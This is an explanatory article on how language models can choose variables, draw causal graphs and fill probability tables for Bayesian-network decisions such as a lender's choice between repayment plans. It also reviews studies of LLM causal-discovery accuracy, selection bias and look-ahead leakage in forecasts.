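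They still expect people to review and refine the diagrams. An automatic check can easily find that a diagram has no decision, but an option that nobody mentioned is much harder to notice. If the lender's description only names plans X and Y, the diagram will probably not include writing off part of the debt, and then the calculation can't recommend it.

### When the reading is wrong

Suppose the lender is considering plan Y for a borrower with large arrears. If the language model reads the arrears as small, the predicted chance of repayment rises from 0.69 to 0.87. Sensitivity analysis of the tables won't find the mistake, because every entry is correct.

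BIRD and ANCHOR both have the language model read the case several times, then take a vote over its readings. This removes random slips, but if the model misunderstands a phrase the same way each time, the vote will still give the wrong state.

Leonelli therefore argues that a language model's reading should not enter the network as a certain fact. The alternative is virtual evidence, which enters the reading as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4:1 for "small" means that the model is four times as likely to report small arrears when they really are small as when they are large. The lender has not chosen a plan yet, so the calculation starts with the 51% of all borrowers who have small arrears:

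- odds of small arrears before the reading: 357 to 343, or 1.04
- odds after the reading: 1.04 × 4 = 4.16
- probability of small arrears: 4.16/5.16 = 0.81
- predicted repayment under plan Y: 0.81 × 0.867 + 0.19 × 0.688 = 0.83

| What the lender enters | Probability of small arrears | Predicted repayment under plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| "Small" with a ratio of 4:1 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
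| "Small" as a certain fact | 1.00 | 0.87 |

If the arrears are large, the correct figure is 0.69, so virtual evidence only reduces the error from 18 to 14 percentage points. It helps more when the network already gives the reading a low probability. If only 10% of borrowers had small arrears, the same 4:1 reading would raise the probability of small arrears to just 31%.

A language model's stated confidence of 80% is not a 4:1 ratio, because the model may already have accounted for how common small debts are, and the network would then count this twice. The model's internal scores are for the next piece of text, not for the states of a variable, and Leonelli considers deriving valid ratios from them an open problem.

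A lender with good records could measure the ratio instead. If the model reports small arrears for 80 of 100 letters from borrowers with small arrears, and for 20 of 100 from borrowers with large arrears, the ratio is 4:1. This is an average, so the ratio should be weaker for a vague letter than for a clear one. Two readings of the same sentence also shouldn't count as separate evidence. Entering both at 4:1 would raise the probability of small arrears to 0.94, even though the second reading adds no new information.

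### Why the mapping from language to variables is unsolved

In a paper from June 2026, Leonelli gives several reasons why no existing method reliably turns text into states of variables. People express the same fact in many ways. An applicant for benefits may say they are unemployed, deny having a job, describe how they spend their days or submit bank statements that show no salary. The same words can also refer to different variables. A borrower who writes "I can't manage any more" may mean their money or their health. And some concepts don't fit into a few states, because they are matters of degree or because, like "acting in good faith", they require a judgement.

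Leonelli adds that nobody can detect these failures by looking at the network's structure. If the language model also prepares the data for the tables, it may systematically miss phrases that indicate a condition. The tables can then reverse the true relationship, so that the condition appears more probable when the text gives no sign of it.

The network can catch some misreadings by comparing the language model's readings with each other. In Leonelli's hypothetical benefit claim, the language model is confident that the applicant is unemployed but also finds weak signs of a regular income. The network flags this combination as improbable, and the language model rechecks only the evidence about income. It now concludes that the applicant has no regular income, and the network calculates an 87% probability of eligibility.

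This would probably catch many careless errors, but it would miss a misreading that fits the rest of the file. The check could also work against applicants whose circumstances are unusual, such as someone without a job who receives regular rent from a lodger. If the system keeps asking until the answers fit together, it may replace a correct reading with a more typical one. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has yet defined when the readings are consistent enough to stop asking.

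### What an expert can check by reading

A lending expert can find many faults just by reading the list of variables. The expert would probably notice that income is missing, that three factors describe the same thing, or that "arrears" has no date. Other faults appear only when someone compares the network with the letters and account records.

| Choice | What an expert can check by reading the network | What requires source documents |
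|---|---|---|
| Factors | Well-known factors that are missing, and duplicates | Circumstances that appear in the files but match no factor |
| Definitions | Whether they give a date and say what counts | Whether the records follow them |
| Cut-points | Whether the line makes sense for lending | How many borrowers are close to it, and how moving it changes the tables |
| States entered for a case | Whether they contradict each other | Whether the letter and the account support them |
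| Likelihood ratio of a reading | Whether it is plausible | How often the language model misreads letters when the true state is known |

If people have approved a network in advance, an expert can check its factors, definitions and cut-points once, and again after each revision. If a new network is built for each case, someone has to check them for every borrower. In either design, someone also has to check the states entered against each borrower's documents.

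## Choosing the graph, and which arrows data can test

In a per-case network, once the lender has its variables, the language model draws the arrows between them. The direction of a single arrow can change which plan the lender should choose.

### Reversing one arrow

The example so far assumes that the lender measured arrears before staff chose a plan, so the arrow runs from arrears to plan. If the arrears figures instead date from three months into the plan and are partly a result of it, the arrow has to run from plan to arrears, even though the counts in the 700 records are the same.

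```
  Arrears-first graph           Plan-first graph

       Arrears                      Arrears
       /     \                      ^     \
      v       v                    /       v
   Plan ---> Repayment          Plan ---> Repayment
```

In the plan-first graph, half the borrowers are on each plan. Large arrears affect 75% of those on plan X (263 of 350) and 23% of those on plan Y (80 of 350). The table for repayment stays the same. For a borrower on plan X with small arrears who repaid, the factorisation gives 350/700 × 87/350 × 81/87 = 81/700, as in the arrears-first graph. The other seven combinations also match, so every posterior is the same in both networks. For example, if a borrower on plan Y did not repay, the probability of large arrears is 41% in both.

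But suppose the lender wants to put all future borrowers on one plan. In the arrears-first graph, the plan can't change the arrears, so 51% of borrowers will have small arrears whatever the lender does:

- plan X: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.83
- plan Y: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.78

In the plan-first graph, the plan also changes how many borrowers end up with large arrears:

- plan X: 0.249 × 0.931 + 0.751 × 0.730 = 0.78
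- plan Y: 0.771 × 0.867 + 0.229 × 0.688 = 0.83

These last two figures are the overall repayment rates. So the lender should choose plan X if the arrears came first and plan Y if the plan came first.

The example depends on the difference between observing and intervening. P(repaid | plan = X) is the repayment rate among borrowers whom staff put on plan X. P(repaid | do(plan = X)) is the rate the lender would see if it put everyone on plan X. To calculate it, a program deletes all arrows into plan, drops the table for plan from the factorisation and sets the plan to X. In the arrears-first graph, this gives

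P(repaid | do(plan = X)) = Σ P(arrears) × P(repaid | plan = X, arrears)

where the sum is over small and large arrears. The observed rate uses P(arrears | plan = X) in place of P(arrears), which gives large arrears a weight of 75% instead of 49%. In the plan-first graph, no arrow points into plan, so observing and intervening give the same answer.

*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) treats the original kidney-stone data like the arrears-first graph, because stone size influenced which treatment patients got. *Causal Theories* (2013) describes the opposite case, in which doctors measured blood pressure after the treatment. The decision should then be based on the overall recovery rates, because splitting patients by blood pressure would hide part of the treatment's effect. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) works through a similar reversal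 with two formal methods, and with both the better treatment "hinges on causal assumptions", so changing the method of calculation doesn't remove the need to choose a graph.

### Graphs that fit the records equally well

The two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences, so observational data alone cannot distinguish them, however many records there are. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider here is a variable with arrows from two others that are not linked to each other.

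The lender's graph links every pair of variables, so it has no such colliders. Its three arrows can be directed in six ways without making a loop, and all six are Markov equivalent. One implies that plan X is better, and two imply that plan Y is better. In the other three, an arrow runs from repayment to plan, so changing the plan would have no effect on repayment, and 80% of borrowers (562 of 700) would repay under either plan.

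The counts don't show the order of events, but the lender knows that repayment comes after the choice of plan, so it can rule out those three immediately. It can settle the direction of the arrow between plan and arrears by checking when staff measured the arrears.

A checker can therefore count an arrow's direction as supported by independences in the data only if every Markov equivalent graph has that direction. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) uses this rule when it has language models draw conclusions from lists of independences. By this rule, the records support none of the directions in the lender's graph.

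### What a missing arrow implies

Data can say more about missing arrows, because each one implies that two variables are unrelated, at least once certain others are known. The method for reading these independences off a graph is d-separation. It follows the paths between two variables and checks whether each is blocked. There are three basic patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Are the outer variables related? |
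|---|---|---|
| Chain | Plan → Arrears → Repayment | Yes, but not among borrowers with the same arrears |
| Fork | Plan ← Arrears → Repayment | Yes, but not among borrowers with the same arrears |
| Collider | Plan → Repayment ← Arrears | No, but they become related among borrowers with the same repayment outcome |

The collider is the least intuitive. If a borrower on the better plan still failed to repay, large arrears become a more likely explanation, so the plan now carries information about the arrears.

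A chain or fork blocks a path if its middle variable is known. A collider blocks a path unless the collider or one of its effects is known. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent.

If a language model leaves out the arrow from plan to repayment, the remaining graph is the fork, which implies that the plan makes no difference among borrowers with similar arrears. Of the 357 borrowers with small arrears, 42 did not repay. If the plan made no difference, about 10.2 of the 87 on plan X would be expected not to repay, and 6 did not. Among borrowers with large arrears, the expected number on plan X was 73.6, and the actual number was 71. A chi-square test adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The total is about 3.2 on 2 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.20, meaning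 that chance would produce a total at least this large about one time in five if the plan made no difference.

The same test works for the other two arrows:

| Arrow left out | Implied independence | Chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between arrears and plan | Arrears and plan are unrelated | 191 | Practically zero |
| From arrears to repayment | Arrears make no difference among borrowers on the same plan | 29 | 0.0000005 |
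| From plan to repayment | The plan makes no difference among borrowers with similar arrears | 3.2 | 0.20 |

So the records clearly show that arrears are related to both plan and repayment, but they can't show that the plan makes any difference to repayment. A more focused test, which looks for a difference in the same direction in both groups, gives a p-value of about 0.12. Comparing the overall rates, which matter in the plan-first graph, gives 0.13. Both of the recommendations the lender has been choosing between could therefore be due to chance. One plan may still be better, since 700 records are too few to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

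The test also doesn't show which way the arrows point. The chain from plan through arrears to repayment implies the same independence as the fork, so it gets the same p-value.

Programs that learn graphs from data reason in the other direction, from independences to arrows. To do this, they usually have to assume faithfulness, which *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) defines as the condition that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from two influences that happen to cancel out. The lender's records nearly violate this assumption. In the arrears-first graph, plan X helps borrowers, but staff gave it mostly to those with large debts, and the two influences nearly cancel in the overall rates.

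The PC algorithm, a standard program, would get this wrong. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link when a test finds the two unrelated. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, it would delete the link between plan and repayment because the overall p-value is 0.13. Because it deleted that link without holding arrears constant, it would then treat arrears as a collider and draw an arrow from repayment to arrears. The graph would then show repayment causing arrears, even though repayment is the last event in the file.

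### Testing a whole graph

A graph with twenty variables can imply more than a hundred independences. Even if the graph is right, about five in every hundred tests will fail at the 5% level, and often more, because many tests have a higher error rate in practice than the stated one. A checker who finds that 15 of 100 implied independences fail can't tell from this number whether the graph is bad.

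Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, provide a comparison. Their method works like this:

1. Count how many of the graph's implied independences fail in the data.
2. Keep the arrows where they are but shuffle the names of the variables at random, and count the failures again.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs that have as few failures as the proposed graph, or fewer.
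4. Work out how many of the shuffled graphs are Markov equivalent to the proposed one. If there are many, the test can't falsify the graph.

Eulig and colleagues applied this to three real data sets for which experts had agreed on a graph or the design of the system suggested one. The share of implied independences that failed was half in data on the fuel consumption of cars, 22% for a network of cloud services and 8% for proteins in human cells. A checker who expected only 5% to fail would have rejected all three graphs, but all three did better than random at the 5% significance level.

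The test can also detect poor graphs. When the researchers simulated experts who knew the links among only 80% of the variables and guessed the rest, the experts' graphs did no better on the test than random, on average. The researchers call a graph that passes "corroborated (but not verified)", because every Markov equivalent graph would pass too.

The method needs more variables than the lender has. If the arrow from plan to repayment is missing, the graph implies only one independence, and which one depends on the variable in the middle. The records fit only the graph with arrears in the middle. But one in three shuffles puts arrears there, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.33. If all three arrows are present, every shuffled graph is equivalent and implies no independence to test.

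### What an experiment adds

If the lender assigned plans by tossing a coin, arrears could no longer influence the plan, so any remaining relation between the two would have to come from the plan's effect on arrears. Even a small trial would settle the direction. With 100 borrowers on each plan, the arrears-first graph predicts about 49 with large arrears in each group, while the plan-first graph predicts about 75 under plan X and 23 under plan Y.

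The lender could look up the date instead. But dates don't help with variables that develop together, such as stress and debt. For those, an experiment may be the only way to find out which way the arrow points.

A trial would also show which plan is better without relying on any graph, although this takes many more borrowers. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 83% and 78%, the lender would need about 850 borrowers on each plan. A lender that uses one approved network could run such a trial once, but if a language model draws a new graph for every borrower, nobody can run a trial for each graph.

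*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proposes a substitute. It proves a limit on how well several common ways of training or prompting language models can separate graphs that generate similar data. In its method, a language model answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another to a certain value, and a separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. This makes the reasoning easier to follow, but the answers still come from a language model, so a checker shouldn't count them as experimental results.

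### How well language models draw known graphs

A language model's general knowledge might determine the arrows if data can't. Researchers usually test this by giving a model the variables of a published network and comparing the graph it produces with the original.

*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) tested two methods. In PromptBN, the language model receives the names, descriptions and states of all variables in one prompt and draws the whole graph without any data. It must write the graph twice, once as a list of parents for each variable and once as a list of arrows. A program checks that the lists match and that the graph has no loops, and prompts the model again if either check fails.

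ReActBN starts from this graph and uses data to improve it. In each round, a program tries every possible addition, removal or reversal of one arrow and scores the result. The language model sees the ten best changes and picks one or stops, for up to 20 rounds. The score is

log-likelihood − (number of free table entries / 2) × ln(number of records)

The first term rewards a graph for fitting the records, and the second penalises it for needing more numbers.

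The next table shows the number of errors in each graph, meaning the arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to get the published graph. The numbers for the two methods are averages over repeated runs. A graph with no arrows has as many errors as the published graph has arrows. The last column is for hill climbing, an ordinary program that keeps making the change that most improves the score.

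| Network | Variables | Arrows | PromptBN, no data | ReActBN, 100 records | Hill climbing, 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Older* | | | | | |
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Child | 20 | 25 | 21.6 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 35.6 | 40.2 | 54.0 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 41.8 | 35.4 | 50.0 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 66 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| *Newer* | | | | | |
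| Blockchain | 12 | 13 | 15.2 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| Covid | 15 | 34 | 45.0 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| Disputed3 | 27 | 34 | 15.6 | 12.2 | 30.8 |

PromptBN reproduced Asia perfectly, and on Disputed3 it made half as many errors as hill climbing did with 100 records. But it made more errors than a graph with no arrows on Hailfinder, Blockchain and Covid. Zhang and colleagues tried nine language models on Covid, and all did worse than the empty graph. ReActBN made fewer errors than PromptBN on seven of the nine networks, but with so few records it also introduced errors into the perfect graph of Asia.

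When counting errors, Zhang and colleagues ignore an arrow's direction if it can differ between Markov equivalent graphs. If a language model drew the plan-first graph when the arrears-first graph was right, they would count zero errors, but the lender would choose the wrong plan.

ReActBN's score has the same limitation, because Markov equivalent graphs always get the same score. When the program offers a reversal that keeps the graph equivalent, the choice depends entirely on the language model's judgement. Choosing by score can also remove an arrow that matters. On the lender's records, deleting the arrow from plan to repayment worsens the fit by 1.7 points but reduces the penalty by 6.6. The network without the arrow therefore scores better, but it would show no difference between the plans for borrowers with the same arrears.

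### Too many arrows

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (August 2026), Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues examined which mistakes language models make. For every pair of variables in six published graphs, they asked 12 freely available models whether the first directly causes the second and whether the second directly causes the first. Using five versions of the prompt brought the total to about 2.5 million questions.

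The models drew far too many arrows. On a network about liver disease, the larger models found 59% of the true arrows on average, but only about 9% of the arrows they proposed were in the published graph. The errors also followed a pattern:

| What the published graph contains | How often the models wrongly said "directly causes" |
|---|---|
| An arrow in the opposite direction | 36.0% |
| Only an indirect effect, through other variables | 40.0% |
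| Neither of these | 28.2% |

Most of these wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The models often identified that two variables were related, but not how. Kumar and colleagues also asked for one of three answers (an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow), but this did not reliably help. They point out that some "wrong" arrows may be defensible, since each published graph reflects its experts' choices.

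An extra arrow is less dangerous than a missing one in that it adds no false assumption, and with enough records the tables will show that it has no effect. But extra arrows make the tables larger, which leaves fewer records for each line. They also make the graph harder to test, because every arrow removes an implied independence. If a language model links every pair of variables, no observational data could contradict the graph.

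Agreement between answers predicted correct arrows better than stated confidence did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping only the arrows that the larger models proposed in at least four of the five prompts raised the share of correct arrows from 25% to 33%.

### Textbook networks in the training data

Language models do best on the networks they are most likely to have seen in training. Asia, a small 1988 network about lung disease, appears in textbooks, software manuals and many papers. A model that reproduces it may have memorized the graph, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a lender's variables.

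*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking a language model for details that nobody could work out by reasoning. Given only the name of the Alarm network, the model listed its 37 variables perfectly. It also reproduced every arrow in the Asia, Cancer and Earthquake networks when given their names and variables.

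They then collected four graphs that experts had published more recently. One common method is to ask the language model about the direct effects of one variable at a time. This method's F1 score was 0.93 on Asia, 0.54 on an 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease, and 0.05 on a 63-variable graph of Covid complications. Newer graphs can also be harder, so the drop isn't due to memory alone. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed widely among themselves.

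Other tests find less memorisation, at least for networks other than Asia. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), the small model gpt-5-nano reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly from its name, but little or nothing of four others, including Alarm. Kumar and colleagues checked all 72 combinations of model and network for signs of familiarity and flagged five, all involving a version of Asia. The larger models also had their biggest advantage over the smaller ones on this network.

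Zhang and colleagues conclude that PromptBN reasons instead of remembering. When they gave the language model only the variables' names, without descriptions, errors on Hailfinder rose from 76.8 to 118.7, and they argue that a model that had memorised the graph would not have needed the descriptions. This is reasonable evidence for Hailfinder, but the model still reproduced Asia without error from the names alone, as one would expect if it had memorised that network.

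In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (November 2026) set out to vary the size of the graph, the prompt, the quality of the descriptions and other conditions, but they ran all their experiments on the Asia network. GPT-5.2 had nearly perfect scores, and nobody can tell from this network how much of that came from memory.

The results for weaker models are more informative. Several proposed too many arrows, such as a direct one from smoking to breathlessness that skips the diseases in between. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 when given names alone and 0.84 when given rich descriptions, on a version of the F1 score that also penalises uncertain answers. But the richest descriptions contained hints about the graph, so the model got part of the answer from the prompt.

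A better procedure doesn't necessarily make a language model as accurate on large networks as on small ones. Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning through Large Language Models*, had three copies of a language model propose, criticise and decide on arrows. The method produced no loops on any network and made no errors on Cancer, but it made 92.8 errors on Alarm, which has 46 arrows.

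None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at judging what causes what. But better general knowledge wouldn't solve the lender's problem, because a model can't determine which graph is right when it is given a variable called "arrears" without a date.

### Combining the language model with data

The most encouraging results come from methods that use a language model and data together. Srivastava and colleagues modified the PC algorithm so that it can't delete an arrow the language model proposed and has to keep its direction. On three of their four newer graphs, the better version of this method clearly beat both sources alone:

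| Graph | Language model alone | PC algorithm alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Covid, breathing | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Bus delays | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Covid, complications | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

These are F1 scores, and each PC score comes from whichever of two versions of the algorithm did better. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) also reports that its combined method beat a prompt-based one, with a much larger margin on data the models were unlikely to have seen than on the textbook network Child.

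An auditor should ask whether the data or the language model prevails when they conflict. The combined PC algorithm keeps an arrow the language model proposed even if a test finds the two variables unrelated. The finished graph doesn't show that there was evidence against the arrow.

*DMCD* (2026) gives the data more weight. The language model drafts a graph, and a statistical program then tests every pair of variables against it, correcting for the large number of tests. The program flags arrows that the data barely support. The language model has no part in the testing, so a checker can repeat the tests exactly.

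Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, divide the work more strictly. The data determine which variables may be linked, and the language model only suggests directions. It answers the same prompt five times, and only unanimous suggestions count. To limit how much the model could rely on memory, Li and Russo tested this on 54 random graphs, with variables from a large database of causes and effects. Individual links may have been in the training data, but the complete graphs almost certainly were not.

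| Variables | Errors, data alone | Errors, language model alone | Errors, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 18.8 | 7.6 |

Here, a reversed arrow does count as an error. The combination was best at every graph size, although the benefit shrank as the graphs grew. The conditions were favourable, with 5,000 records for each graph, no hidden common causes, and descriptions written by a language model that had seen the true graph. Poor suggestions harmed the results even when the evidence from the data was good.

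This division helps an audit because the checker knows exactly what depends on the language model. Suppose a program of this kind dropped the link between plan and repayment because of the p-value of 0.20. The language model then has to choose the directions of the two remaining links. If it draws arrows from arrears to both plan and repayment, the plan makes no difference, and the calculated repayment rate is 80% under either plan. If it reverses the arrow between arrears and plan, the rate is 85% under plan Y and 76% under plan X. The records fit both graphs equally well, so the checker has to ask when the arrears were measured.

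## Filling the tables: selected records and probabilities from the language model

Once the variables and arrows are in place, the tables need numbers. So far, the lender has used all 700 records to fill them. In a per-case network, the language model picks past cases that it considers similar to the current one, and a program counts them. In other designs, the language model writes the probabilities itself.

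### What selection does to a table

A probability table should contain P(outcome | parents). A table filled from selected records contains P(outcome | parents, selected) instead, which is the probability among the records that the language model picked. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(outcome | parents, selected) = P(outcome | parents) × P(selected | outcome, parents) / P(selected | parents)

The last two terms compare how often the model picks records that have this outcome with how often it picks any record on the same line of the table. If the rates are equal, the selection does not bias the estimate.

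Of the 80 borrowers with large arrears on plan Y, 55 repaid. If the language model keeps 44 of these 55 and 10 of the 25 who did not repay, it has selected 80% of the repaid debts but only 67.5% of all 80 records, so the table shows 0.6875 × 0.80/0.675 = 0.81 instead of 0.69. If the lender uses the arrears-first graph to choose one plan for everybody, and the other tables stay the same, the calculated probability of repayment under plan Y rises from 0.78 to 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.815 = 0.84. Plan X stays at 0.83, so the selection changes the lender's choice from X to Y, even though every record is genuine and a checker who divides 44 by 54 will find no error.

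It takes less than this to mislead the lender about a single borrower. For someone with large arrears, the probability of repayment is 73.0% under plan X and 68.8% under plan Y. If the language model keeps only 44 of the 55 repaid debts under plan Y and 16 of the 25 others, that plan's figure rises to 73.3%, making it look better than plan X.

A language model can cause this without being told to favour plan Y. If it sees the outcomes, they can influence which cases it selects as similar. Hiding the outcomes helps, but a note in the file such as "customer now up to date" still reveals them. Picking records by arrears or plan alone would distort the tables for arrears and plan, but not the repayment table, because each line of that table already holds both constant.

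To detect uneven selection, a checker needs the records that the model left out. A random pick of 54 from the 80 records would include about 37 repaid debts. The model's selection included 44, which is 3.5 standard errors higher.

### Which past cases count as similar

A selected table can also be better than the full one. Suppose the borrower has a steady income, and the language model picked the 54 records because those borrowers did too. Then 81% may be a better estimate for this borrower than 69%. The records alone don't show whether the model chose them for a good reason.

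Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every person belongs to many groups, and the frequency of an outcome can differ from one group to the next. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption. Both figures can be true, and they give opposite advice to an English person with consumption. The lender has the same difficulty with a borrower who has large arrears and is on plan Y:

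| Group | Share who repaid |
|---|---|
| All borrowers | 80% |
| Borrowers on plan Y | 83% |
| Borrowers with large arrears | 72% |
| Borrowers with large arrears on plan Y | 69% |

In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist, which favours the last line of the table. But the lender could narrow this group further by income or by contact history, and may not have enough records to do both. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the difficulty also affects theories that don't define probability as a frequency. Someone therefore has to choose the group, even with a better formula.

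If the lender writes down a rule for selecting similar records, such as "same plan, same size of arrears, last three years", a checker can reapply the rule and dispute it. When a language model judges similarity case by case, its criteria may change from one borrower to the next, and a checker sees only the records it selected.

### Too few records for each line

Each added parent splits the records into smaller groups. If repayment had four parents with three states each, its table would have 81 lines, and 476 records would average about six per line. If four of six borrowers repaid, the estimated rate would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 90%.

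In most tables, the records are spread less evenly than this average suggests. Suppose the parents are unrelated and each has three states, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The most common combination would have about 62 records, and about 20 of the 81 lines would probably have none.

Many programs add a small amount to every count, a practice called smoothing. These amounts act as imaginary records. If a program adds one repaid and one unpaid debt to every line, a line with no real records shows 50%. Unless the table also shows the counts, readers cannot distinguish this figure from a 50% based on a thousand borrowers.

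A credal network keeps the difference visible by giving each entry a range instead of a single probability. The program then finds the lowest and highest posterior that any combination of values within these ranges would produce. One common way to set the ranges, which Peter Walley proposed in 1996, is to add a small number of imaginary records and count them first all as unpaid and then all as repaid. With two imaginary records, the ranges are:

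| Records on the line | Repaid | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0–100% |
| 6 | 4 | 50–75% |
| 80 | 55 | 67–70% |

These ranges show how much an entry depends on the imaginary records. They don't cover all the chance variation, so the range for six records is narrower than the confidence interval. If the ranges for two plans overlap, the network may not show which is better, and the lender has to collect more data or ask a person to decide. Exact calculation is also much harder than in an ordinary network.

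Ranges of this kind do not account for selection. The 54 selected records give plan Y a range of 79–82%, well above the 72–73% for plan X, so the wrong plan looks clearly better. The lender would have to widen the range to allow for how unevenly the model might have picked records. If the model might have been anywhere from half to twice as likely to pick a repaid debt as an unpaid one, the true rate could be from 69% to 90%. Plan X's 73% is inside this range, so the selected records no longer show which plan is better.

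### Knowledge of what happened next

Checkers usually test a system on past cases, using only records from before each decision, but a language model can still bring in information about what happened later. Suppose the lender tests its system on borrowers from January 2020. The language model was trained on text about the pandemic that followed, so it may add a variable for jobs in restaurants or pick records from an earlier recession. This look-ahead leakage makes the system look better in the test than it will be for new borrowers, because no text yet exists about what will happen after their loans are decided.

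Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, point out that the bias is in the model's weights, where an audit of the data can't find it. Hindsight can also leak in when the model isn't predicting anything. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, separate tasks whose answers would change with hindsight from those whose answers wouldn't. Copying a company's name from a document is usually safe, but judging what is relevant or risky is not. Choosing variables and selecting similar records both involve such judgements.

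Most measurements come from finance and economics, where outcomes are public and dated. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% afterwards, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time.

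In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found a way to check whether a model obeys such instructions that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They give a model the same economic statistics twice, with the same instruction to ignore later events. The first prompt has the real date of the forecast, and the second a date long after the model's release. If the model obeyed the instruction, the two sets of forecasts should match. None of the models they tested passed. Passing would not prove a model free of leakage, but failing casts doubt on its accuracy in tests on past data.

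Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, separately measured whether a language model remembers an outcome and whether it uses that memory in a forecast. They first gave Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. On 7,806 such questions about dates in 2024, after its training data ended, it almost always answered "unknown".

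They then had the model judge whether 91,357 news headlines were good or bad for the company's shares. These judgements predicted the next day's returns better where the model remembered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in memory strengthened the link by about 32%. In a second task, predicting companies' investment from calls with analysts, the figure was 12%. Neither effect was significant for periods after the training data ended.

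*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that look-ahead bias was modest when predicting share returns from news, after comparing models trained only on text up to a given date with ordinary ones. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *DatedGPT*, using twelve models of their own, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. When each model rated headlines from the year after its data ended, a rise of one standard deviation in the rating went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines with hindsight, the figure was 0.330. A later version of the earlier study's models showed no such gain, which Yan and colleagues attribute to its weak overall performance. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so a lender can't infer it from a study of share prices.

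### Attempts to close the leak

The simplest remedy is to hide names and dates, which works well when the model sees only numbers. In *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), language models traded Chinese shares using price data alone. With the stock symbols visible, one model recommended a company as a "defensive blue-chip", a description it could not have learned from the prices. With the symbols hidden and the numbers unchanged, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. Ten models then tried to identify the company and date from the masked data. The best succeeded in 1.5% of cases, even with five guesses at the company and a margin of seven trading days for the date.

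Text is harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from companies' calls with analysts. GPT-4o still identified the company in more than 85% of calls for each of seven large technology firms, and in every call for Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A borrower's letter is more like these calls than a list of prices. The model has probably never read about the borrower, but if the letter mentions a closed restaurant and a payment holiday, the model could work out the year.

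Masked data can still be useful for prediction. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) hid company names from a group of trading agents and reported good returns for the risk taken in the first seven months of 2025, though the advantage shrank in steadily rising markets.

Li and colleagues try to subtract the memory while the model is writing. Their method runs the model twice for each piece of text it produces. One run sees the financial data, and the other gets no data and a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers. The program combines the scores that each run gives to a possible next word:

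(1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

The weight α rises when the model is unusually confident about a particular company and date, and falls to zero when there is no sign of specific memory. Across five models, the method cut average simulated returns for 2010–2020 by up to 67%. It hardly changed the three larger models' results for 2025, which came after their training. We would expect this if the method removed mainly memory. But a checker needs access to the model's internal scores to use the method, and cannot directly tell how much memory is left.

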